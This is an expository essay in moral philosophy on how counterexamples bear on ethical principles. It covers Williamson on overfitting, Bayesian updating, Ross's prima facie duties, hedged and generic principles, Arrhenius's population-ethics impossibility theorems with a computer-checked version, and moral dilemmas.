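Philosophers often respond to a counterexample by repairing the theory, and Williamson thinks this can go wrong too. He compares it to drawing a curve through measurements on a graph. A scientist can always fit a polynomial with *n* adjustable coefficients exactly through *n* points with different horizontal positions. But some of the measurements are wrong, and the curve passes through those as well. It will almost certainly miss the next measurements, and if the scientist keeps adding coefficients to fit them, it may swing more and more wildly. Scientists call this overfitting. A simpler curve misses some points but makes a faulty measurement easier to spot.

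Someone who started with "every lie is wrong" could overfit in this way by adding an exception for lying to a murderer at the door, another for bluffing at cards, and another for each new case. Her principle would then match her verdict on every case, so she would never have reason to suspect that one of those verdicts was mistaken.

Williamson's main example is the effort to define knowledge. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier described cases in which a person has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know. Philosophers then spent decades proposing more complicated definitions, each of which met new counterexamples. Williamson conjectures that no definition of this kind is correct, including the original, so the example illustrates overfitting but doesn't show that bad verdicts ever led philosophers to reject a true theory.

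### Lowering confidence without refuting

A less drastic approach is to treat a verdict as fallible evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, we multiply the odds we gave a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident in a principle (odds of 9 to 1) and then learns that nearly everyone rejects what it implies about some case. She thinks there was a 5 percent chance of this if the principle is true, since those people would then be mistaken, and a 95 percent chance if it is false. She multiplies her odds by 5/95, or 1/19, which makes them 9 to 19 and lowers her confidence to about 32 percent. A second, independent counterexample of equal strength would lower it to about 2 percent.

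Different assumptions give very different answers:

| What the reader assumes about the verdict | Ratio | Confidence in the principle afterward |
|---|---|---|
| It is 95 percent reliable | 1/19 | 32 percent |
| It is 95 percent reliable, but half the likely alternatives to the principle agree with it about this case | 1/10 | 47 percent |
| It is 70 percent reliable | 3/7 | 79 percent |
| People would reach it whether or not the principle were true | 1 | 90 percent |

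Someone who traces a verdict to self-interest or disgust is trying to show that the assumption in the last row holds. These figures are only illustrations. Two careful people can apply the same rule to the same case and still reach very different conclusions if they disagree about how reliable the verdict is.

### Whether anything could count against the theory

In *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a review of the book that contains Williamson's argument, Greco (2025) calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter". Williamson is known for holding, for instance, that a single hair can make the difference between being bald and not being bald. The book's case studies come from metaphysics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of language, so applying its lessons to the sheriff case extends them to ethics.

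Readers discussed the review on a philosophy blog, in Leiter Reports' *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025). One praised Greco for stressing a tension with Williamson's earlier work, in which evidence consists only of what we know and so is always true. The new book treats verdicts as "data", which can be false. Another replied that Greco should have stressed more that the two positions are consistent. The difference between evidence and data matters a lot for McCloskey's argument. If we know that the sheriff must not frame the man, then utilitarianism is false, but if the verdict is only a piece of data, a utilitarian can treat it as a faulty measurement.

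In *Biting Bullets*, Greco presents accepting some counterintuitive results as necessary for having theories that explain things. People who reject all moral principles can accept every verdict they find convincing, but they can't use a principle to explain any of them. A theory that explains verdicts has to be rigid enough to conflict with some that people find convincing.

But even a rigid theory can't be tested if its defenders dismiss every verdict that conflicts with it. A utilitarian's theory has definite implications, but if they say "so much the worse for common opinion" about the sheriff, the surgeon and every later case, no verdict can count against it. Popper wanted to ban this kind of protection in science. A commenter on Leiter Reports similarly complains that Williamson, in his work on language, labels robust patterns of use as mistakes and blames them on faulty heuristics.

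However, Williamson thinks that blaming a heuristic requires evidence and explanation. He considers someone who insists that knowledge is justified true belief and that a heuristic misleads us about Gettier's cases. He says this person must name the heuristic, give independent evidence that we use it, and show how it produces our verdict. They must also explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief and not to something that fits our verdicts better. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do any of this.

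A utilitarian could try to meet similar conditions in the sheriff case. Framing innocent people nearly always does more harm than good, so perhaps we have learned to condemn it automatically and can't stop even when it would do more good than harm. To support this explanation, the utilitarian would need evidence that we condemn framing because of its usual effects. McCloskey could answer that we condemn it because it is unjust, and that our verdict stays the same when the effects change because framing is still unjust.

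### Whether philosophers use intuitions as evidence at all

Herok (2023), in *Biting the bullet*, draws a more radical conclusion from the practice. He argues that philosophers defend so many counterintuitive conclusions because they don't treat intuitions as evidence, and so are free to dismiss them.

Herok denies only that philosophers publicly support a claim by pointing out that it seems true. He accepts that they use premises that happen to seem true, and that intuitions help them discover arguments and make those arguments clear and persuasive. One of his examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson, who for decades held that the bystander may turn the trolley. She changed her mind after Alexander Friedman persuaded her that nobody could explain why turning it would be permissible. She didn't report that the case had begun to strike her differently.

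Another example is David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He starts from widely accepted claims, such as the claim that we have no duty to create happy people. But he says their wide acceptance is no reason to think them true. Herok concludes that Benatar uses these claims as common ground, meaning premises he expects readers to grant for whatever reason.

One objection is that people can use evidence and still reject some of it, as scientists do with faulty observations. McMahan's account even predicts startling conclusions, because strong intuitions often conflict and anyone who wants to be consistent has to give some of them up. McMahan says that this has led philosophers who trust intuitions to conclude that infanticide is sometimes permissible, or that people in rich societies should give away most of their wealth. Herok considers eight explanations of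 this sort and argues that none fits the texts he studies.

Nevin Climenhaga also objects. He defines evidence for a claim as whatever raises its probability, and says that people use something as evidence if it would raise their own confidence. By that test, a philosopher can use an intuition as evidence without mentioning it in print. Herok replies that philosophy is a public activity, in which only the reasons people offer one another count. Herok may be right about published arguments, but readers also have to decide what to believe about the sheriff, and they can't learn from his account of how philosophers write whether to trust their own reactions.

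### When the verdict is not shared

Herok's idea of common ground fits what happened between McCloskey and Smart. McCloskey could expect most readers to agree that the sheriff must not frame an innocent man, so he did not need to argue the point to them. Once Smart refused to grant it, McCloskey needed to argue from something else that Smart accepted.

If Smart had also believed that it is always wrong to punish someone for a crime they didn't commit, the case would have exposed a contradiction in his views, whatever he felt about the sheriff.

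A counterexample can also give a person some reason to doubt a principle if she rejects the verdict but isn't certain that it is false. If she is sure that the principle conflicts with the verdict, her confidence in the two can't add up to more than 100 percent. For example, if she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the sheriff must not frame the man, she can be at most 70 percent confident in any principle that requires him to do it. Learning that nearly everyone condemns the sheriff should also lower her confidence in the principle if she regards other people's judgments as even slightly reliable.

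She can avoid this only if she has good reason to think that people would condemn the sheriff whether or not he was acting wrongly. If she does, and nothing else she believes supports the verdict, she can consistently keep the principle, and the counterexample gives her no reason to abandon it. Smart came close to this position, but he still disliked the result and had to decide whether his dislike was a sign that utilitarianism was false or just part of the common moral consciousness he had learned to distrust.

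## Principles that allow exceptions

The case of the murderer at the door can lead someone to give up the principle that lying is always wrong, but they can still believe that lying always counts against an act. The householder's lie doesn't refute this weaker principle, since he can have some reason not to lie and a stronger reason to save his friend.

To refute the weaker principle, a critic has to find a lie whose being a lie doesn't count against it at all.

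### Ross's prima facie duties

The classic account of such principles is in Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by not going. Ross thought she should break the promise, but the promise would still matter. She would feel some compunction, and she ought to make it up to her friend.

Ross called keeping the promise a prima facie duty. A prima facie duty is an act whose kind, such as keeping a promise, would make it one's actual duty if the act were not also of some other morally significant kind. His list of these duties, which he did not claim was complete, also includes repairing wrongs, returning services, helping others and not injuring them.

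Ross compared prima facie duties to gravitation. Each body tends to move toward another, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. A rising balloon therefore doesn't refute the law of gravitation, and similarly a justified lie doesn't refute the principle that lies tend to be wrong. Ross apologized for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant a real feature of the act. Many philosophers now say "pro tanto", meaning "to that extent".

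Ross also reversed the usual view of which moral beliefs are most secure, by trusting general principles more than judgments about particular cases. He thought that mature people who reflect on the principles can see that they are true, much as they can with an axiom of arithmetic. But he thought that we have only "more or less probable opinions" about what to do in a particular case. Every act has many morally relevant features, some of them unknown to us, and Ross found no general rules for comparing their importance. So the householder can't use Ross's principles alone to work out whether to lie.

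### Withdrawing a conclusion without contradiction

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. If someone believes that every lie is wrong and then adds that the householder's lie is not wrong, her first belief still implies that it is, so she contradicts herself.

Principles that allow exceptions need a logic in which new information can remove a conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered the same need in the 1960s while designing a formal language for programs that model a changing world. Such a program has to presume that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

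The philosopher John Horty uses a later system of this kind, default logic, to model moral reasons. A default is a rule for drawing a conclusion from a fact unless something prevents it. Suppose the householder accepts two defaults:

- **Honesty:** if a statement is a lie, don't make it.
- **Rescue:** if a statement is the only way to save an innocent life, make it.

He also gives Rescue priority over Honesty. A known fact triggers a default when it meets the default's condition. A triggered default defeats a lower-ranked one if their conclusions conflict. The householder then reasons as follows:

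1. He knows only that "no" would be a lie. This triggers Honesty but not Rescue, so he concludes that he should not say it.
2. He learns that only a "no" will save his friend. This triggers Rescue, which conflicts with Honesty and defeats it. He now concludes that he should say "no".

He withdrew his earlier conclusion and never accepted both conclusions at once, so he has not contradicted himself. He also still accepts Honesty, which still applies to his "no", much as the broken promise still matters in Ross's view.

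A computer could check every step of this reasoning, but it couldn't check the ranking, which is a moral judgment. If the householder ranked Honesty above Rescue, the same procedure would give Kant's answer. If he ranked neither above the other, he could draw either conclusion, but not both. The calculation confirms what follows from his defaults and their ranking, so people who disagree about whether to lie to the murderer can accept the calculation and still disagree about the ranking.

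### Lies with nothing against them

Rescue defeats Honesty because it is more important. A different kind of exception arises when nothing counts against a lie in the first place, as may be true of bluffs in a card game. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen discusses a similar case, the board game Diplomacy, which is no fun unless the players lie rampantly. Some philosophers think a lie told in the game isn't even slightly wrong.

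Someone who thinks that lying always counts against an act could insist that the lie counts slightly against the player's move and that the fun of the game outweighs it. But Ross's own account suggests that the lie doesn't count against the move at all. He traced the duty not to lie to a promise that people implicitly make when they enter a conversation, and Diplomacy players make no such promise to each other during the game.

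Particularists take cases like this as evidence that morality doesn't depend on principles. On their view, principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*). Other philosophers have looked for principles that hold despite such exceptions.

Väyrynen proposes *hedged principles*. He starts from the idea that if lying is a reason against an act, something explains why, and he calls this explanation the reason's normative basis. The hedged principle about lying is that an act's being a lie is a reason against it whenever the act has the property that makes lying such a reason. A lie without that property is a permissible exception. For example, if lies are wrong because they deny people a truth they are owed, lies in the board game Diplomacy are exceptions because the players have agreed to a game of deception.

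Mark Lance and Margaret Little defend *defeasible generalizations*, which hold under privileged conditions. In a post about their view, Levine gives two examples from science: fish eggs turn into fish, and a struck match lights. Very few fish eggs become fish, but we still learn something from the generalization about what fish eggs are. Similarly, Lance and Little think that lying always counts against an act under privileged conditions, and that we understand the exceptions by how they depart from those conditions. The game Diplomacy, for example, departs from them because the players agreed to play in a setting where lying did count against an act. Väyrynen objects that Lance and Little treat it as a basic fact that certain conditions are privileged, when the normative basis could explain why they are.

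### "Lying is wrong" without "always"

Everyday moral rules are often stated without "always". Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, compare "lying is wrong" with what linguists call generics, such as "snakes are venomous". That sentence is true even though only about 15 percent of snake species are venomous, so a generic doesn't need to be true of most members of a group.

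A generic can still be refuted. An albino raven doesn't refute "ravens are black", but Europeans gave up "swans are white" after finding many black swans in Australia. These were a separate species that inherits its color, so being white was not part of being a swan. For Popper, one black swan was enough to refute "all swans are white", but refuting the generic took many black swans and an explanation of their color.

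Lerner and Leslie think moral generics can fail in the same way. Their example is the claim that sex outside a religiously consecrated marriage is wrong. A critic can point to many secular marriages that seem morally unproblematic and argue that the best explanation is that religious consecration isn't what makes sex permissible. This argument relies on more than one verdict and on a judgment about which explanation is best.

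Generics may also explain why some false universal principles seem obvious. Lerner and Leslie describe experiments in which Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg asked adults whether generalizations were true. Participants accepted statements like "all tigers have stripes" 78 percent of the time, and statements like "all lions have manes" 51 percent of the time, although lionesses have no manes. Ignorance doesn't fully explain these mistakes. In a follow-up experiment, some participants first answered questions about which sex has the feature. On 19 percent of trials, they correctly said that one sex lacks it and then still accepted the "all" statement.

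Lerner and Leslie conclude that people often judge an "all" statement by asking whether the corresponding generic is true. If we do this in ethics, "lying is always wrong" may seem obvious only because "lying is wrong" is true. That feeling would then be a poor reason to reject the verdict that the householder may lie. These experiments were about animals and objects, but Lerner and Leslie extend the result to ethics by arguing that people think of wrongness as part of what lying is, much as they think of stripes as part of what it is to be a tiger.

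### Comparing cases that differ in one feature

To find out whether a feature has any moral force, philosophers often compare two cases that differ only in that feature. Ross did this with promises. Suppose you can produce 1,000 units of good for one person or 1,001 for another. If everything else is equal, Ross thinks you should produce the 1,001. But if you have promised the 1,000 to the first person, he thinks such a small gain doesn't justify breaking your word. Since the two cases differ only in the promise, the promise must have some moral force.

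A utilitarian can reply that keeping the promise also strengthens people's trust in promises, which adds some amount of good *x*, and that breaking it weakens that trust, which subtracts *y*. The totals are then 1,000 + *x* for keeping the promise and 1,001 − *y* for breaking it, so keeping it may do more good.

Ross answered by changing the numbers. Suppose that breaking the promise would produce 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z* units before we subtract the damage to trust, where *z* is tiny. After subtracting *y*, we have:

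Keeping the promise: 1,000 + *x*

Breaking the promise: 1,000 + *x* + *z*

The utilitarian now has to say that you should break the promise for the sake of *z*. Ross thought that hardly anyone believes this. He also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else's trust is at stake, but the promise still seems to bind the man who made it.

The arithmetic is easy to check, but the conclusion also depends on Ross's verdict that *z* isn't enough. Even if we accept that verdict, the comparison shows only that promises matter in this case. People who conclude more assume that an act's moral status is the sum of separate amounts contributed by each of its features, an assumption Shelly Kagan called the "additive fallacy". If that were true, a feature that makes a difference in one pair of otherwise identical cases would make the same difference in every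 such pair.

But features may combine in other ways. Suppose that a lie counts 10 points against an act, multiplied by how far the listener relies on the speaker's honesty, on a scale from 0 to 1. A lie to a trusting friend then counts 10 points, and a lie in a game of Diplomacy counts nothing. We would conclude that lying matters if we compared honest and dishonest friends, but that it doesn't if we compared honest and dishonest Diplomacy players. We couldn't infer from either comparison how much a lie counts in other settings.

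Kagan's objection is a bigger problem for people who defend pro tanto principles than for people who attack them. No number of comparisons can prove that a feature counts in every case, as defenders need it to, but one case in which it doesn't count is enough to refute the principle. Tooley's notes suggest such a case against the principle that pleasure is always good in itself. Someone happens to see other people suffering and enjoys the sight. The world doesn't seem any better if this person enjoys it a lot than if they enjoy it a little. The person is an onlooker instead of a torturer so that readers can't confuse their disapproval of the torture with a judgment about the pleasure.

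But critics usually rely on addition too. Tooley's method for refuting a pro tanto principle is to find an act that isn't wrong and has nothing important in its favor, and conclude that nothing counts against it. This assumes that anything counting against the act would show up in the total. But a lie in Diplomacy might count slightly against a move and also make the game slightly more fun, so that the two effects cancel. If a critic changes the example to remove the fun, the players may no longer be playing the same kind of game.

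### Whether weighing is reliable

Williamson warned that philosophers' verdicts may come from unreliable rules of thumb, and he suspects that weighing reasons is one of them. People talk as if they put the reasons for an act on one side of a scale and the reasons against it on the other. He gives an example in which this method fails.

Someone draws a number at random from 1 to 12, and you bet $100 on whether it is even or odd. A completely trustworthy informant tells you that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7. Three of these four numbers are even, so you have a good reason to bet on "even". Another completely trustworthy informant tells you that the number is 7, 8, 10 or 12. On its own, this would also make "even" 75 percent likely. If you simply add the two reasons together, you will be more confident in "even" than before. But the only number on both lists is 7, so you are certain to lose if you bet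 on "even".

A defender of weighing might say that each report becomes a reason to bet on "odd" once you have heard the other. Williamson answers that weighing then contributes nothing, because you need another method, in this case probability theory, to tell you which side each reason supports. He allows that weighing may usually give the right answer in realistic cases, but he thinks its failures can have practical consequences. For example, a court that compensates a Black woman for discrimination by adding the harm of being Black to the harm of being a woman could do her a serious injustice.

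The betting example shows that adding up reasons can fail, but not how often it fails in ethics. We know it fails here because we can calculate the number independently. We have no comparable way to check whether someone has correctly weighed a promise against a rescue.

This criticism applies less to Ross than his talk of a "balance" of rightness over wrongness might suggest. He compared judging an act to judging a poem, because we don't work out how beautiful a poem is by reasoning from its separate beauties and defects. But then someone who disagrees with his judgment of an act has no calculation to check.

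### Whether the exceptions make a principle empty

Critics complain that principles with exceptions are compatible with anything. If "lying is wrong" means "lying is wrong except when it isn't", no case could refute it and it is uninformative.

Philosophers of science have faced the same complaint about laws that hold only "other things being equal". Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, argues that such a clause doesn't make a law's meaning hopelessly unclear. But people who disagree about lying often also disagree about which other things have to be equal, so a defender of a moral principle needs to say more about which things those are.

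Väyrynen agrees that some exception clauses are useless. One example is in the principle that lying is a reason against an act unless something prevents it from being one. We knew that already, and it doesn't help us recognize or understand an exception. Listing all the exceptions would be more informative, but he doubts that anyone could finish the list. Adding to it after every difficult case could also lead to overfitting. And even a complete list of exceptions wouldn't explain why they are exceptions.

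He solves this by hedging the principle with whatever explains both the rule and its exceptions. The principle then becomes testable once someone says what the explanation is. He considers two explanations. Lying may be wrong because it undermines the useful practice of trusting what people say, or because the listener is owed the truth. The second is close to Constant's view.

We can test both explanations by adapting Ross's story of the dying men. Suppose one of them lies to the other for his own amusement, and nobody will ever find out, so the lie doesn't damage trust in general. If lies are wrong only because they do such damage, this lie isn't wrong, and anyone who thinks it is has to reject that explanation. The other explanation fits this case but may fail in a different one. A stranger who idly asks what you earn isn't owed the truth, but some people would still feel uneasy about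 lying to him.

A defender of a principle can still avoid a counterexample in two ways. Väyrynen allows that the normative basis may itself have exceptions. Perhaps lies are wrong because they undermine people's autonomy, but some people deserve to be deceived. He also says that if promises bind us for two different reasons, "promises ought to be kept" expresses two different principles. Both moves may be correct, but someone who makes them after every counterexample brings back the problem the hedge was supposed to solve.

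### What the extra safety costs

The different versions of the principle about lying give the householder very different amounts of guidance:

| Principle | What it implies about the householder's "no" | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every lie is wrong | He must not say it | One lie that is not wrong |
| Every lie is wrong unless it is needed to save an innocent life | He is exempt from the ban | One other lie that is not wrong |
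| Lying always counts against an act | He has some reason not to say it | One lie that has nothing against it as a lie |
| Lying counts against an act if, and only if, the listener is owed the truth | He has no such reason, if a murderer is not owed the truth | One lie that counts against an act although the listener is not owed the truth, or that doesn't count although the listener is |
| Lying counts against an act if the act has whatever property makes lying a reason against it | Nothing, until someone names the property | An argument that no single property plays this role |
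| Lying is wrong (as a generic) | Nothing definite about this lie | Many cases that are best explained by denying that lying as such is wrong |

A principle that is harder to refute with a single case usually gives less guidance about what to do. The householder can conclude from the absolute ban that he must not lie. The pro tanto principle gives him one reason against lying, and he still has to decide how important it is. With the generic, he may not even be able to tell whether his own lie is an exception.

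The weaker principles are also harder to test. A critic of the absolute ban has to defend only the verdict that the householder's lie isn't wrong, which many readers find clear. A critic of the pro tanto principle needs a verdict about whether one feature of an act has any force, and people may be much less sure about that. Counting cases won't show whether a hedged principle is true. Väyrynen imagines a violent world in which most killings are necessary self-defense. If killing in self-defense is a permissible exception, "killing is wrong" could still be true there, even though most killings would be exceptions.

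This is no reason to reject the weaker principles, since morality may be this complicated. But critics can make them easier to test by asking a defender to explain her exceptions before she hears the next case. If she says that lying matters only because it damages trust in general, and then condemns the dying man's secret lie, the critic can show that her two statements conflict and that she has to change one of them.

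## Proving that a set of moral commitments is inconsistent

Some conflicts between moral commitments, like the one over the dying man's secret lie, are obvious once a critic points them out. Others are harder to notice because the commitments are inconsistent only when all of them are taken together. Some of the best-known examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

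### A, A+ and Z

Suppose we can measure how good a life is for the person living it. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for that person, a life at 100 is excellent, and a life at 1 or 3 is barely worth living. Now compare three populations:

| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 100 people at 101, plus 10,000 others at 1 | 20,100 | About 1.99 |
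| Z | 10,100 people at 3 | 30,300 | 3 |

Each of the following statements is plausible:

1. **Dominance addition:** if we make everyone in a population better off and add people whose lives are worth living, the result is at least as good as the original.
2. **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** if two populations are the same size, and one has perfect equality and more total welfare, that one is better.
3. **Transitivity:** if X is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as W, then X is better than W.
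4. **The verdict on Z:** Z is not better than A.

These commitments can't all be true. By (1), A+ is at least as good as A, because the original 100 people each gain a point and the 10,000 newcomers have lives worth living. By (2), Z is better than A+, because both contain 10,100 people, everyone in Z is equally well off, and Z has 10,200 more units of welfare. By (3), Z is therefore better than A, which contradicts (4).

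This is a version of the mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes proofs of this kind as cycles, in which the principles require each outcome to be better than the next and the last to be better than the first.

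If we drop any one of the four statements, the other three are consistent. To confirm this, we only need a ranking of the populations that fits them:

| Ranking, best first | Statement it violates |
|---|---|
| By total welfare: Z, A+, A | The verdict on Z |
| By average welfare: A, Z, A+ | Dominance addition |
| By the welfare of the best-off person: A+, A, Z | Non-anti-egalitarianism |
| In a circle: A is better than Z, Z is better than A+, and A+ is as good as A | Transitivity |

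The four statements are therefore a minimal inconsistent set, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if we remove any one member. Logic doesn't determine which one to remove.

### Arrhenius's theorems

Some philosophers avoid the inconsistency by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius has looked for proofs that start from weaker conditions, which fewer people would reject. Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, gives short versions of six of these proofs.

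Arrhenius's second theorem is close to the example above, but it replaces non-anti-egalitarianism with two other conditions. Egalitarian dominance holds that a population with equal welfare is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second. Inequality aversion holds that we can make up for a loss to the best-off group by raising a large enough worst-off group to the same level. In Thomas's proof, everyone in A+ first moves to a welfare of 2, which inequality aversion allows, and then to 3, which is better by egalitarian dominance.

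Inequality aversion doesn't specify how large the worst-off group has to be. If we go by total welfare, 9,900 newcomers are enough, since each of the original 100 people loses 99 points and each newcomer gains one. Someone who gives more weight to the losses of the best-off might require a billion newcomers, but the proof would also work with that many.

The wording of dominance addition also matters. Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually claims only that the original population is not better than the enlarged one. With that wording, the proof shows that A is not at least as good as Z. Someone who thinks that A and Z can't be compared could accept this and still deny that Z is better than A.

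Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) does not use dominance addition. It also replaces the Repugnant Conclusion with a worse one, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This says that for any population of excellent lives, and any number of terrible lives, a population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living would be better. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

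His theorem is that no ranking of populations satisfies egalitarian dominance together with four further conditions:

- **General non-extreme priority:** we can make up for a slight loss to one person by raising enough other people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives.
- **Non-elitism:** we can make up for a slight loss to one person by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
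- **Weak non-sadism:** there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those.
- **Weak quality addition:** adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

Non-elitism concerns a single slight loss, which makes it look modest, but the proof applies it many times. Suppose that gains to ten worse-off people are always enough to make up for the loss. Then eleven people at 3 are at least as good as one person at 4 and ten at 1. Lowering each of those eleven people to 2 requires ten more people at 1, or 110 in all. So 121 people at 2 are at least as good as one person at 4 and 120 at 1.

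Each step multiplies the population by 11. Going from 101 down to 2 takes 99 steps, and we end up with about 10¹⁰³ people for every person who started at 101. Few readers can clearly judge a population that large, but the proof only requires them to judge each step. Arrhenius assumes that populations of every finite size are possible.

### A proof checked by computer

Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, encoded Parfit's paradox for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. In place of Z they used Parfit's population B, which is the same size as A+, perfectly equal, and slightly better off on average. They entered three statements:

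- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A.
- B is better than A+.

Sledgehammer, a tool that searches for proofs, derived a contradiction from the three statements and transitivity. Without transitivity, Nitpick, a tool that searches for examples, found one in which all three statements are true. The example has three possible worlds. World 3 is better than world 1, and world 1 is better than world 2, but worlds 2 and 3 are equally good.

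A reader can check the example more directly than the proof. Parent and Benzmüller report that Nitpick prints its examples in full, and they confirmed by hand the ones it found for the paradox. Sledgehammer lists the premises it used but not the derivation, so a reader has to rely on Isabelle/HOL or reconstruct the argument.

To encode the paradox, they also had to make choices that an informal proof can leave open. They defined "A is at least as good as B" as "A is permitted, given that A or B happens", and counted something as permitted if it happens in at least one of the best worlds. But "best" could mean at least as good as every other world, or just not beaten by any other world. These two definitions can pick out different worlds when some worlds can't be compared.

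If "best" means "at least as good as every other world", transitivity makes the three statements inconsistent. If it means "no other world is better", Parent and Benzmüller found that the statements can all be true, even with transitivity, as long as there is an endless series of better and better worlds. Their tools showed that the statements can't all be true with up to seven worlds, but ran out of time with more, so Parent and Benzmüller proved by hand that the series has to be infinite. They regard this solution as questionable, but it shows that whether the paradox is inconsistent depends on what "best" means.

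They also found that we don't have to give up transitivity completely. It is enough to require that no series of worlds, each strictly better than the next, leads back to where it began. Nitpick's three worlds already meet this weaker requirement.

### A mistake in a published proof

Arrhenius published his sixth theorem, which has five conditions, in 2009 and 2011. In 2016 Thomas found that the proof mixed up the order of "every" and "some", which is like concluding that some day is everyone's birthday because everyone has a birthday.

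In Arrhenius's exact statement of weak quality addition, for any background population, such as the people who already exist, there is some number of terrible lives that would be too many to add, however many lives barely worth living came with them. That number can vary with the background population. The proof needs a single number that works for all background populations, because it constructs one that includes a group of excellent lives whose size depends on how many terrible lives there are and how bad they are.

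Thomas repaired the theorem by proving a slightly weaker conclusion. This amounts to assuming a slightly stronger version of weak quality addition, in which the same number applies to every background population. Thornley adopts the stronger version in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* and still finds it compelling. Thomas thinks the weaker conclusion is not much less repugnant than the original, but admits that the difference between them isn't easy to understand.

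A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step if someone had entered the whole argument. But it couldn't have assessed whether the stronger condition is as plausible as Arrhenius's original condition. Readers who found the original obvious have to consider the new one separately, and they can easily fail to notice that the condition has changed.

### Whether welfare falls in small steps

Thomas's repair leaves in place another assumption, that a finite series of slight losses can lead from excellent lives to terrible ones. Thornley calls this Finite Fine-Grainedness and credits Thomas and Carlson with pointing out that Arrhenius's theorems depend on it.

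Roger Crisp's story of Haydn and the oyster gives a reason to doubt it. A soul in heaven can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77 after a successful and cheerful career, and the life of an oyster with mild pleasures that lasts as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. Perhaps matching Haydn's life would take something like love or autonomy, which don't come in slight amounts.

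A view called Lexical Totalism makes this precise by giving each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as love and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. We compare two lives by their higher goods first and use the lower goods only to break ties. If Haydn's life is (5, 0) and the oyster's life after *n* days is (0, *n*), then each extra day makes the oyster's life better, but it never becomes as good as Haydn's.

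We compare populations in the same way, after adding up each kind of good. Suppose that the people in A have lives at (1, 0). In A+, they have (1, 1) and the 10,000 newcomers have (0, 1). Everyone in Z has (0, 3). The totals are:

A: (100, 0)

A+: (100, 10,100)

Z: (0, 30,300)

A+ is now the best of the three and Z the worst. This doesn't violate non-anti-egalitarianism, because Z no longer has more total welfare than A+. The original example ruled out this view by putting every life on a single scale.

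Lexical Totalism also satisfies all five conditions of Arrhenius's sixth theorem, even in the stronger version. On this view, a slight loss affects only lower goods. No number of slight losses can turn an excellent life into one that is barely worth living, so the proof fails.

Arrhenius had considered a related objection to his assumption that there are only finitely many welfare levels between any two, which is that there might always be another level in between. He replied that we could then pick out a series of levels as closely spaced as we like and run the proof with those. This is a good answer to someone who thinks there are too many levels, but not to someone who thinks there is a gap that small steps can't cross.

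Thornley repairs the theorems by replacing their conditions about slight losses with conditions about slight increases in the risk of a loss. In practice we need to rank gambles over populations, because we can't be certain which population will result from what we do. Even if no life falls between Haydn's and the oyster's, the probability of getting the oyster's life can rise from 0 to 100 percent in small steps. Thornley proves that no ranking of gambles satisfies all the new conditions, whether or not welfare itself falls in small steps. Defenders of the lexical view then have to reject one of these conditions, but they may find a condition about risk easier to reject than the one it replaced.

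### When conflicting duties are a contradiction

Moral commitments can also conflict by making demands that nobody can meet together. Suppose the householder with the murderer at his door believes:

1. I ought to answer truthfully.
2. I ought to protect my friend.
3. I can't do both.

On Ross's account, at most one of these is his actual duty, and the other is only a prima facie duty. But some philosophers think that he could really be under both obligations, and that he will do something wrong whatever he does. They call this a moral dilemma. It may be a terrible situation, but it isn't yet a contradiction, because none of the three statements denies another. To derive one, we need two more principles:

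4. If I ought to do one thing and I ought to do another, then I ought to do both.
5. If I ought to do something, then I can do it.

(1), (2) and (4) imply that he ought to do both, but (3) and (5) imply that it is not the case that he ought to do both.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), avoided the contradiction by rejecting (4), which philosophers call agglomeration. Other evaluations don't combine in this way. It can be sensible to buy one house and sensible to buy another without being sensible to buy both. Williams thought that a conflict of duties is often more like a conflict between desires than between beliefs. Learning that two of my beliefs conflict gives me a reason to think one is false, but if I can't satisfy two desires, I may act on one and still have the other. Similarly, he thought that someone who acts on one of two conflicting duties can reasonably regret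 not acting on the other.

Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), counted rules as consistent if there is some possible situation in which people can obey all of them. She imagined a card game in which two players each turn up a card, black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, the rules give opposite results, but they are still consistent because the cards might fall so that this never happens. By this standard, "tell the truth" and "protect your friends" are consistent, even though the householder can't obey both.

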